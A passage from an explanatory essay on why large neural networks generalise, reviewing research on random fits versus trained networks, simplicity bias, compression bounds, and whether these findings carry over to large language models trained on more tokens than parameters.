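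*Neural Redshift* (2024) found that this result depends on the architecture. It repeated the experiment with another loss function, and random fits still generalised, but not in an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. Fitting the training images perfectly was therefore not enough for a network to generalise without a favourable parameter–function map.

Chiang's group compared random fits with trained networks that had similar training loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. They acknowledged that trained networks would otherwise have done much better, because most random fits have a higher loss.

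### Why the starting weights mattered

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that that comparison had put the trained networks at a disadvantage. Chiang's group had picked each starting weight at random between −1 and 1, which makes a network's scores very large. Once such a network gets the training labels right, training almost stops. For example, if the right digit's score is 20 higher than the other's, the correction is about two billionths of its maximum size. The border between the classes may then remain very close to some training images.

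Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 trained LeNets and 2,000 random fits, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang's starting weights, the trained networks averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for the random fits. With standard starting weights, which are scaled to the size of each layer, the trained networks averaged 96.3%. The accuracy of the random fits stayed about the same, because multiplying all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network by the same positive number does not change its classifications.

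The researchers also trained networks starting from random fits, which already classified every training image correctly. Training still nearly always improved their test accuracy. This is strong evidence that, at least with so few images, gradient descent tends to find solutions that generalise better than a typical random fit.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of LeNets, multilayer perceptrons and small ResNets, using up to 32 images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. As the networks got wider, the trained ones improved in every comparison, but the accuracy of random fits hardly changed, except for a slight improvement for narrow LeNets on CIFAR-10. The chance that random weights would fit the training images also stayed about the same.

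This is the most direct test so far of how extra width helps, and the benefit came from training. Random fits did not improve with width, as they should have if wider networks had a larger share of good fits. They did not get worse either, so the extra weights alone did not cause overfitting.

The improvement with width that Chiang's group saw came from how they adjusted the loss. They divided a network's score by the product of its layers' norms, which is only a loose upper limit on how steep the function is. Peleg and Hein instead divided it by the steepest slope they measured at any training or test image. Among random fits with the same adjusted loss, accuracy rose with width under Chiang's adjustment but fell under Peleg and Hein's. Peleg and Hein therefore relied mainly on plain average accuracy, which needs no adjustment.

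The adjusted score also measures how far the border lies from the images relative to the function's slope. It increased strongly with width in trained networks but only slightly in random fits. By this measure, wider networks learned smoother functions mainly because of training.

When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest LeNet on 400 images instead of a few dozen, it fitted them all and generalised well. The narrow network could therefore represent good solutions, but gradient descent did not find them with the smaller training sets. This counts against the idea that larger networks generalise better because they can represent better solutions. In this experiment, the extra width seems to have made good solutions easier to find.

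Adding layers, by contrast, made random fits generalise worse, while trained networks either got worse or stayed the same. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training images by chance. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture because it appeared with both random fitting and training, but they do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

### A case where width provably removes the bias

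Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that randomly chosen weights that fit the training data can generalise worse as a network gets wider. Their proof covers *matrix factorisation*, in which a simplified network learns a table of numbers by multiplying tables of weights.

Suppose five tasters each rate five mangoes, and every rating is the taster's generosity times the mango's quality. Ten numbers, one for each taster and one for each mango, determine all 25 ratings in the table. Such a table is simple in the sense that it has rank one. A learner has to work out the ratings from 15 measurements, each a weighted sum of ratings.

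In a wide network with random weights, each rating is the sum of many random terms, and the 25 ratings become nearly independent. Fitting the 15 measurements then gives no information about the ten remaining combinations of ratings. Alexander and colleagues proved that as width grows, random weights that fit the measurements become no better than random weights that ignore them. By contrast, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights can recover the table if the network has two layers and the measurements are suitable.

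Depth has the opposite effect, because multiplying many random tables together gives a table close to rank one. The group proved that random fits become almost perfect as depth increases, provided the true table also has rank one. They confirmed both trends in experiments with five-by-five tables.

| Change | Networks | Random fits | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width | Peleg and Hein's image classifiers | Mostly unchanged | Better |
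| More width | Alexander and colleagues' matrix factorisation | Worse, down to chance | Good throughout |
| More depth | Peleg and Hein's image classifiers | Worse | Worse or unchanged |
| More depth | Alexander and colleagues' matrix factorisation | Better | Good throughout |

The two studies disagree about depth, possibly because a bias towards rank one suits the tasters' table perfectly but may not suit images. The width theorem doesn't cover rectified units, and it fixes in advance how closely the network has to fit the measurements. For any given width, a stricter requirement might still lead to good random fits.

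### Larger training sets

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspect that the answer depends on the amount of data. They point to a 2026 experiment with larger training sets by Yang and colleagues (not the group behind the theorem on description length). In many of the models tested, most weight settings with low training loss predicted at least as well as carefully trained networks. In one case, however, this advantage disappeared when the networks were wide enough.

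Pakman and colleagues tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, with all ten classes of MNIST or of Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Guess and check would be hopeless here, because random labels would match even 30 images only once in 10³⁰ attempts. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics instead, on networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1:

1. Sort the possible weight settings into bins by training accuracy and test accuracy, and give every bin the same initial size estimate.
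2. Flip a few weights. If the new setting is in a bin with a smaller estimate, accept it. If the estimate is larger, accept with a probability equal to the old estimate divided by the new one.
3. Increase the estimate for whichever bin the walk is now in, so that it becomes less attractive.
4. Once the walk has visited all the bins about equally often, make the increases smaller and continue until the estimates settle.

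The final estimates give the relative number of weight settings in each bin. Nearly all the settings that fit every training image had a test accuracy close to a single value, so guess and check would almost always find a network with about that accuracy. The researchers compared this value with the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent. In three architectures with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, the advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew.

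This could reconcile the earlier results. When there are few examples, many bad functions fit them, and gradient descent has to avoid those functions. More examples rule out more of them, so a random fit is more likely to be good. But the gap would also shrink if both methods were approaching the best accuracy possible for the task. A smaller gap therefore means only that gradient descent's preference makes less difference to test accuracy, not that the preference has disappeared.

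### Lottery tickets

Larger networks may also do better because they give training more useful starting points. The *lottery ticket hypothesis*, on which Hubinger drew, comes from experiments by Frankle and Carbin in 2018. They trained a network, removed the smallest weights and reset the rest to their original random values. The smaller network that remained, often less than a fifth of the original size, could then be trained alone to about the same accuracy. It did worse with new random weights, so its success depended on its starting values as well as its connections. They called such subnetworks "winning tickets".

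The conjecture about size is that a larger network has more tickets. A layer of 20 units contains 184,756 groups of ten, and a layer of 40 contains about 848 million. These groups overlap, so their chances of a useful start are not independent. But even if a layer consisted of separate blocks, each with a 1% chance of a useful start, the chance that at least one block had one would be about 10% with ten blocks and about 63% with a hundred.

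This would explain why Peleg and Hein's networks improved with width when they were trained but not when they were found by guess and check. Guess and check never trains the weights it draws, so a subnetwork that would be easy to train gives it no advantage. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether wider networks do better because they have more winning tickets or because gradient descent prefers smoother functions in them. A winning ticket also does not necessarily compute a simple function just because it has fewer weights.

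### How long networks remember their starting weights

If good starting weights explain why large networks succeed, those weights must influence the final result. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested one aspect of this by changing the overall scale of the starting weights. They trained ResNet9s on CIFAR-10 at scales between 0.1 and 2.5 and compared the average test accuracy at each scale. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst scales, with 128 images per batch.

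| Training method | Gap in test accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| The same with learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| The same with learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Learning rate 0.01 and a strong weight penalty | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Standard well-tuned recipe | 0.0 |

At the lowest learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although training accuracy stayed above 99.5%. Extending training from 300 passes to 5,000 barely changed the gap. The well-tuned recipe combined a high learning rate with momentum (which carries over part of each previous step), weight decay and data augmentation, and reached 94.2%.

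The example of the mango with two measurements shows why a weight penalty helps. Without one, the starting weights (2, −1) stay in the solution permanently. A penalty multiplies them by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. If both are 0.01, about 37% of their original contribution remains after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000. The penalty also shrinks the useful weights, but fitting the training data keeps restoring those.

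Das and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on the sum of ηλ over all steps when there is a penalty, and on the sum of η²/b when there isn't, where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the penalty and b is the batch size. The second sum reflects the random variation between batches. Multiplying the learning rate by ten increases it a hundredfold, while going from 300 passes to 5,000 increases it only about 17-fold. Results from different batch sizes roughly lined up when the group plotted them against this sum.

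These experiments concern only the scale of the starting weights. Training could erase the effect of that scale while the trained network still depended on the weights' particular values, as with a winning ticket. Even if training erased all effects of the starting weights, the architecture would still have an influence, because the parameter–function map stays the same throughout training. The results do suggest that the bias researchers measure in random networks can differ from the bias of the trained networks that people use.

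### Models too large to sample

The sampling experiments use networks far smaller than current models, which can have billions of weights. Guess and check has been used with up to 32 images, and Pakman and colleagues' method with up to 600. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead estimates the volume of weight space around a trained network. But as Pakman and colleagues note, such work measures the volume with low training error, not how much of that volume also has low test error. Das and colleagues' largest network was a ResNet110, trained on CIFAR-10.

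Researchers therefore don't know whether a random setting of a large language model's weights with the same training loss would predict new text as well as the trained model does. They also don't know whether widening the model would make such random settings better, or only help training find better ones.

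## Why should simpler solutions generalise better?

Even if large networks do find simple functions, whether because of their architecture or gradient descent, this alone would not explain why they predict well. A method that tended to find complicated functions could also fit the thirty mangoes perfectly, so we still need a reason why it would do worse on the next thirty.

### No free lunch

Suppose the shopper notes only whether a mango is soft and whether it is brown, which gives four kinds. The shopper has tasted two kinds and found that hard green mangoes are bad and soft green ones are good. Two rules that fit are "good if soft" and the more complicated "good if soft or brown, but not both". They disagree about both kinds of brown mango. The table shows how many brown kinds each rule gets right, for every way the brown mangoes could turn out.

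| Hard brown | Soft brown | "Good if soft" | "Soft or brown, but not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 2 | 0 |
| Good | Bad | 0 | 2 |
| Good | Good | 1 | 1 |

Both rules get one out of two right on average, and so would any other rule. This is true whatever labels the green mangoes have, so every learner gets half the untasted kinds right on average across all sixteen labellings. In 1996, David Wolpert proved more generally that every learning method has an accuracy of 50% on examples it has not seen, averaged over all yes-or-no problems. This is one of several results known as *no-free-lunch theorems*.

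The average treats every labelling as equally likely, which is a strong assumption. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, give the example of someone who sees a million 1s in a row and has to guess whether the next digit is 1 or 0. If all sequences were equally likely, the million 1s would be no help.

The classical guarantee for classes of low capacity is only that the training error will be close to the error on future mangoes, so it still holds. A preference for simple functions is supposed to lead to a function whose error is actually low. It can do so only if the problems people give to networks have simple answers more often than they would if every possible problem were equally likely.

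### How far real data compress

Goldblum and colleagues argue that simpler solutions do generalise better. Using a standard program, they compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 MB, including the code needed to decompress it. The same data shuffled at random compressed to 837 MB. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 GB, and to 9.69 GB after shuffling. If all files of the same length were equally likely, the chance of one compressing as much as the reviews did would be less than one in 10 to the power of a billion.

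These are inputs, but a classifier has to predict labels. Reviews could be highly compressible even if nobody could predict their labels from the text. The group therefore also compressed labels, using Lotfi and colleagues' method of sending a compressed network followed by corrections to its predictions. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most tables in a collection from unrelated fields, this took far fewer bits than sending the labels directly.

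That would be practically impossible with random labels. Goldblum and colleagues prove that if the labels are random, then with high probability every classifier p satisfies

average training loss ≥ ln C − (ln 2/n) · (K(p) + smaller terms),

where C is the number of classes, n is the number of examples and K(p) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. For 50,000 images in ten classes, guessing gives a loss of 2.30. A classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe cannot get below about 2.16, even on the images it trained on. So when a classifier with a short description fits its training labels well, those labels are not like coin tosses.

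Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether one preference for simplicity suits very different kinds of data. They took tables on subjects such as ad clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per feature. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures are unrelated, so convolutional networks lose their usual advantage. Small convolutional networks still learned to predict the labels, and guarantees based on compressing the networks came close to their actual test errors.

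All this is good evidence that commonly used data sets are far from random. It is weaker evidence about learning problems in general, because people tend to build data sets for tasks they expect a machine can learn. The group acknowledges that nobody can prove mathematically what real-world data are like.

The evidence that networks share this preference before training is mixed. The group had GPT-2 language models of three sizes generate sequences of 100 symbols, where each symbol was one of two tokens. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The table gives averages over 100,000 sequences.

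| Source of the sequences | Base | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with random weights | 98.00 | 97.99 | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 after training | 60.81 | 48.41 | 46.34 |

Coin tosses average 98.36. There are enough samples to be sure that random weights differ from coin tosses, but the difference is tiny and doesn't grow with model size. In a test with sequences of ten symbols, the untrained models produced the most repetitive ones far more often than coin tosses would, so the averages don't show the whole effect. Still, most of the preference for repetition in this experiment came from training on text, and larger models showed a stronger preference only after that training.

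### A flexible class with a soft preference

Wilson builds on these results. He calls a preference that rules nothing out a *soft inductive bias*, and his main example is the polynomial whose penalty grows with the power of x. The learner chooses the weights w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, one for each power of x, to minimise

misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ²,

where γ is greater than 1.

If three mangoes have softness 0, 0.5 and 1, and sweetness scores equal to their softness, the line y = x fits perfectly, and so does the curve y = 3x − 6x² + 4x³. With γ = 2, the line has a penalty of 2 and the curve has a penalty of 18 + 144 + 128 = 290. The polynomial that fits with the lowest penalty stays within 0.02 of the line between the first mango and the last, but differs slightly from it because the penalty also applies to the line's slope. If the shopper writes down 0.9 for the middle mango by mistake, no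 line fits all three scores, and the polynomial uses higher powers to fit the wrong one.

Wilson also tries a polynomial of degree 150. It fits both simple and complicated data reasonably well, and can also fit pure noise perfectly. It therefore behaves like the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, although nothing about it is mysterious.

The example depends on the right penalty. In a well-known textbook, a polynomial of intermediate degree is the most probable, which Wilson attributes to a prior that treats all powers alike. With a prior that favours low powers, the most probable degree could be arbitrarily high. A reader had made nearly the same point about Nakkiran and colleagues' polynomials. High degree is harmless if the preference suits the data, but the theory of polynomials doesn't supply that preference.

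Goldblum and colleagues tried a soft preference with real networks. They trained GoogLeNet, a fairly small convolutional network that does well on small data sets, and ViT-B/16, a large transformer that does better on ImageNet. They then took a weighted sum of the two networks' scores and penalised the transformer's share.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
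| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both, with a preference for GoogLeNet | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination nearly matched or slightly beat the better network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but scored three points lower on CIFAR-100. This shows that a large model does not have to do badly on small data sets if it has a suitable preference. But the preference here was for one particular network, and the people who chose that network knew what it was good at.

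Wilson relies on established theory, including the Occam bound, which depends on the length of a function's description, not on the number of other functions in the class. The bound can therefore give a useful guarantee for a network trained on real labels but not for the same network trained on random ones. To explain double descent, he adds that larger networks have more flat regions in their weight space, where the data constrain fewer directions and solutions are easier to compress.

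Wilson's account is least secure where it concerns size. He writes that larger models take less memory to store after training than smaller ones, but the convolutional networks that Lotfi and colleagues compressed took slightly more as they got wider. He also relies on the "guess and check" experiments to argue that good solutions take up most of the space, but Peleg and Hein found that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data generalised hardly any better when they were wider. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models appear to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

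### Data from short programs

*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026), first circulated in 2024, proves that, under certain conditions, the simplest network that fits the training data perfectly must also predict well. The paper defines a small programming language with whole-number variables, loops, comparisons and basic arithmetic, and assumes that some short program in this language produces the labels. The learner chooses the network with the shortest description among those that fit perfectly.

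The proof has three steps:

1. Any program in the language can be turned into a network of rectified units that gives the same answers. If the program has L statements and V variables, none of which ever exceeds B, the network's description takes at most about L³V² ln B bits, up to a constant factor.
2. The learner's network has a description at least as short as this one, because this one also fits the data perfectly.
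3. There are few networks with such short descriptions, and a bad one is unlikely to fit many examples by luck.

Suppose the program's network takes 100 bits to describe. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ networks have descriptions that short. A network that is wrong about more than a tenth of all inputs has at most a 0.9ⁿ chance of fitting n examples. With 700 examples, the chance that any network with both that error rate and a description that short fits them all is therefore below 5%.

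One example is recognising prime numbers. If the learner sees n random numbers between 1 and N, each labelled as prime or not, its error is at most proportional to (ln N)/n. A learner that always answers "not prime" has an error of only about 1/ln N, so n has to be much larger than (ln N)² before the bound guarantees anything better. For numbers up to a million, (ln N)² is about 190. But the constant of proportionality includes L³V², where L is the number of statements in the program and V is the number of variables, and this factor is over 10,000 when both are seven.

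The theorem requires independent examples, labels without errors and a sufficiently large N. Its description scheme can also replace a repeated stretch of weights with one copy and a count, so a program's loops still have short descriptions when they become layers. The choice of scheme matters because a network's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Chatterjee and Sudijono also extend the theorem to noisy data. If a fraction ρ of the labels is corrupted, the error is of order ρ, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n.

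The theorem's largest assumption is that the learner finds the shortest network. Nobody has shown that gradient descent does this. The theorem explains why simple solutions should predict well when the data come from short programs, but it doesn't establish whether real data do.

### Simple classes and simple functions

The counting step in that proof works for any list of networks fixed before seeing the data, however complicated the networks are. Sterkenburg and colleagues use this observation to object to explanations based on simplicity.

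Suppose that before tasting anything, the shopper draws 1,024 jagged borders at random. If one of them fits all thirty mangoes, the shopper can be 95% confident that it is wrong about fewer than 29% of future ones. The same guarantee would hold for 1,024 smooth borders, because it depends on how many borders the shopper draws, not on their shape. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who observed in 1978 that the simplicity of the candidates is "only incidental" to such arguments.

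The classical theory therefore supports a preference for simple *classes* of functions, without assuming that the world is simple. The newer explanations appeal to simple individual functions, such as the smoothest one or the one with the smallest norm. In Sterkenburg and colleagues' view, researchers who do this call a mathematical property simplicity and then invoke Occam's razor to justify preferring it, without a comparable theorem to support them. Calling the property simplicity hides a substantial assumption about which functions are likely to be right, and that assumption needs explaining.

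Compression bounds are not really an exception, although they apply to a single trained network and give a stronger guarantee when it has a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that such a bound depends on a prior, which fixes in advance how many bits each function takes. The bound is tight only if functions that are short under this prior happen to fit the data. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to the structure in real data sets, which is again an assumption about the problem. Bounds based on the norm of the trained weights are not an exception either, since they use the norm to pick out a class and then prove a result about the whole class. They are also usually too loose to be useful for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

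### What a defender can reply

A defender of the newer explanations can point out that a compression bound holds whether or not its prior is realistic. As Wilson stresses, the prior need not contain the true function, and the training procedure need not use it. A bad prior only makes the bound looser. Researchers can check how tight the bound is by compressing the network and measuring its training error. If the compressed size and the training error are both low, the guarantee follows, and its only assumption about the data source is that the examples are independent.

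The classical theory is in much the same position. Its guarantee for straight borders holds in every possible market, but the shopper gets a useful prediction only if some straight border fits the mangoes, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. In both cases the mathematics limits the gap, but a good fit depends on the data. This reply seems right, though limited. For networks that compress well, the link between a short description and a small gap has been proved.

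But the Occam bound doesn't explain the case that made the subject puzzling, a perfect fit to noisy labels. Suppose that 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels are wrong. Recording which ones are wrong, and which wrong class each was given, takes about 68,000 bits, and a network that fits them all has to contain that information. The bound then allows a generalisation gap of 0.69, even if the rest of the network takes no bits to describe. Sterkenburg and colleagues also ask whether Wilson's use of the bound is a form of regularisation, which trades fit for simplicity. If so, it is a classical explanation for networks that leave some labels unfitted, and perfect fits still need a different explanation.

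The reply also doesn't explain why short descriptions fit real data so often. Chatterjee and Sudijono's theorem, for example, assumes that a short program generated the data.

### Where the fit could come from

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to fill the gap, without endorsing any of them. One is to assume that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen has proposed, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. A principle so general is hard to justify. One could cite the success of neural networks as evidence for it, but then it could not also explain their success.

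Another possibility is that people make the data simple. For CIFAR-10, people chose ten classes and discarded pictures that didn't clearly belong to any of them. This kind of sorting could leave data sets with patterns that are easy to find. The explanation works less well for language models, which learn from text that people mostly wrote for other purposes.

The remaining option is to give up on a general principle and ask which preferences suit which kinds of data. Batterman and Woodward (2025) do this for photographs, arguing that deep networks are well suited to finding the particular statistical regularities of natural images, including correlations among many pixels at once and patterns that recur at different scales. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this approach a retreat because it might not lead to anything that should be called simplicity.

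Goldblum and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which were designed for images, did better than guessing on tables about airline delays. This counts somewhat against the view that each field needs its own preference among solutions. But doing better than guessing is a weak test, and a preference that helps a little in every field may still be the wrong one for a particular task.

### When networks ignore the better clue

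In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets in which a preference for simplicity does harm. Each example was a list of 50 numbers, and each number was a clue to the label. For a simple clue, one threshold separated the two classes. For a complex clue, the classes alternated in five or seven bands, so a classifier needed four or six thresholds. With mangoes, colour would be a simple clue if all those past a certain shade were good, and softness would be a complex clue if good and bad mangoes alternated in five bands of softness.

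In one data set, the first clue was simple, the other 49 had five bands, and each clue was enough to predict every label. A network that combined them all would have been much harder to fool. To see which clues the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled some of them among the test examples. The networks did no better than chance when the simple clue was shuffled, but did as well as before when all the complex ones were. A network with 2,000 hidden units also relied on a single simple clue and not on the 249 complex ones.

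The same happened with pictures. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a car, or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard architectures reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. They could have reached 95.4% accuracy using only the vehicles, but replacing the vehicles did not change the networks' answers. Such a network would fail completely if the digits stopped matching the vehicles.

The bias did no harm on new examples of the same kind until a further experiment, in which the researchers made the simple clue uninformative for a tenth of the examples. Using that clue alone could then give at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 clues had seven bands and was still perfectly reliable.

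| Hidden units per layer | Test accuracy, one hidden layer | Test accuracy, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| 200 | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| 300 | 94.8% | 94.7% |

The networks fitted between 98% and 99.9% of their training examples, but on new examples they used only the unreliable clue. When the researchers removed that clue, the same networks learned the complex clues from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy. Widening the networks or tuning their learning rates, batch sizes and weight penalties made almost no difference.

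A preference for short descriptions would not have caused this. Of 10,000 training examples, the simple clue is useless for about 1,000, and storing their labels takes about 1,000 bits. A rule based on one complex clue needs only five more thresholds than a rule based on the simple clue, and it has no exceptions to store. The shortest solution that fits every training example therefore uses a complex clue, and it also predicts new examples perfectly. The networks seem to have learned the simple clue first and then memorised the labels of the remaining examples, which made the whole solution longer.

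These tasks use artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers have relied on such data because "feature" has no general and rigorous definition. In a real photograph, it is hard to identify the available clues, let alone judge how simple each one is. Shah and colleagues call the wider relevance of their findings a conjecture.

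### Larger networks and minority groups

Extra size didn't help in those experiments, and it can also increase error. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied data in which an irrelevant clue matches the label for most examples but not for a minority. Growing a network well past the size needed for zero training error could raise its test error on the minority, even while its average test error fell.

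They trace this to a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. Suppose 950 of 1,000 mangoes come from a region where all the brown ones are good and all the green ones bad, and the other 50 come from a region where the reverse is true. Softness correctly predicts quality for 90% of mangoes from either region. A large network that relies on colour has to memorise 50 exceptions, while one that relies on softness has to memorise 100. A large network that tends to memorise less will therefore use colour and misjudge new mangoes from the smaller region. A small network cannot memorise the exceptions, so it has to rely on softness if the smaller region gets more weight in training.

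Throwing away part of the majority solved the problem for large networks, but giving the minority more weight did not. If the shopper keeps only 50 mangoes from each region, colour has 50 exceptions and softness has 10, so the same preference now favours softness.

This complicates the idea that larger networks generalise better because they find simpler solutions. The larger network may well find the solution with fewer exceptions and have the lower average error, but still be the worse choice for anyone who buys from the smaller region.

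### Tasks that need a different preference

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues (2025) argue that the best strength of the preference for simplicity varies from task to task. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) reports that they let networks learn new activation functions in place of the standard ones. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney and colleagues trace the usual simplicity bias to rectified units and conclude that networks with these units are close to optimal for classifying images but not for learning from tables. This conclusion is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' experiments on tables, in which convolutional networks did well but did not have to outperform networks with a different bias.

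The preference for simplicity that works best varies even among image tasks. Chang, Wang and Sun studied CLIP models, which match pictures to written descriptions. They simplified some models by smoothing the bend in each rectified unit, and others by scaling down the signals between layers. They measured simplicity as the ratio of a model's response to broad, gradual changes in an image to its response to fine detail. For one model, smoothing the units raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42.

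After further training on particular tasks, the simpler models did better on images that differed from their training data. The more complex ones better withstood adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool that particular model. The first result is compatible with the work of Shah and colleagues, who blame simplicity bias for failures on unfamiliar data, because the two groups measure different things and a simple clue causes trouble only if it stops being reliable. The digits above the vehicles were simple and easy to change, whereas the broad shapes in a photograph may stay the same when the camera or setting changes.

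## Do these results carry over to large language models?

The argument that larger networks find simpler solutions is about which solution a network finds when many fit the training data perfectly, and most of the evidence for it comes from networks that fit all or nearly all of their training examples. Large language models do not usually fit their training data this closely. A large language model typically trains on most of its text only once, has fewer parameters than training tokens, and finishes with a loss well above zero. Larger language models may therefore do better for reasons unrelated to which perfect fit a network finds.

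Some loss would remain however large the model was, because text is not fully predictable. After "the mango is", the next word could be "ripe", "soft" or "mine", and the best a model can do on new text is to give each word a suitable probability. To reach zero loss on its training text, it would have to memorise which word came next in every passage, and it has little chance to do that when it trains on each passage only once. It also predicts each passage before training on it, so its loss during training is close to its loss on new text. That leaves hardly any difference between the two for simplicity to explain.

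### Tokens per parameter

DeepSeek (2026) trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of two recent open models, on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so it saw about 21 tokens per parameter. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 49 billion. That is 673 tokens per active parameter. The total parameter count is the better guide to how much a model can store, while the active count determines how much computation each token takes.

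The table compares the two DeepSeek-V4 models with earlier models from *training tokens per parameter*, a list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development.

| Model | Year | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | 2022 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 39 | 39 |
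| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 16 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 113 | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 21 | 673 |

By this count, language models have matched Rohin Shah's 2019 expectation that powerful AI systems would be heavily underparameterised. Every model in the table had more training tokens than parameters, and Epoch AI records a single pass over the data for most of the models on its list. Exceptions include CodeT5+, a 2023 model for computer code that made almost eleven passes. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the number of training tokens per active parameter in open models has roughly tripled every year since 2022. But some of the largest models have stayed near 20 tokens per parameter when all parameters are counted.

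### How much a model can memorise

Comparing tokens with parameters is a crude test, because it assumes that each parameter can store one token. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much models store. They trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so a string contains 704 bits, and because the tokens are random, no general pattern helps to predict them. If a training string can be encoded in 104 bits using the trained model, the model has memorised the other 600.

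As the number of strings grew, the total memorised bits rose and then levelled off. The group took this plateau as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, could hold about 25 million bits, or 36,000 strings. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits in each number were not used to memorise strings.

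The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the set-up. Gradient descent may miss weights that would store more, and Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other architectures or ways of training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter for its transformers in a similar test with random labels.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro could not come close to memorising its training text, even if it stored 3.6 bits per parameter. Its parameters would then hold 5.8 trillion bits, or 0.17 bits for each of its 33 trillion training tokens. To fit the text perfectly, it would have to predict so well from general patterns that only 0.17 bits per token were left to memorise. For comparison, the Pythia models' loss of around 2 nats is 2.9 bits per token. A much larger model will have a lower loss, but 0.17 bits per token would be exceptionally low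 for ordinary text. This estimate extrapolates far from a measurement on small models, but the gap is wide enough to allow for a large error.

Morris and colleagues did find double descent, but by varying the amount of data rather than the size of the model. Test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, and fell quickly once the information exceeded that capacity. The fall reflected real improvement on web text, but on random strings it can only bring a model back to even guessing, since new strings are unpredictable. They suggest that a model that can no longer memorise every passage has to share information between passages, which leads it to general patterns.

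In these experiments, the models beyond the peak that predicted well were too small to memorise their data, whereas Hubinger's argument concerns models that are more than large enough to do so. Almost all of today's language models are too small to memorise their training text. Enlarging one without adding text moves it towards the peak, so if the larger model does better, the second descent cannot be the reason.

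However, a language model may still memorise a few passages perfectly even though its average loss is far from zero. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more text than it could hold, and it could reproduce one rare Japanese sequence in full from a single token.

### Repeating scarce text

Developers can train with a single pass over the data only while they have enough fresh text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation spent on pre-training (the main stage of training, on general text) grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by 3%. A developer who has run out of text can use extra computation for more parameters, more passes over the same text, or both. Either choice makes it easier for the model to memorise particular passages, so the conditions again resemble those of the earlier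 image experiments.

According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on an equal total amount of fresh text. Further passes still brought gains up to about sixteen, but none after forty.

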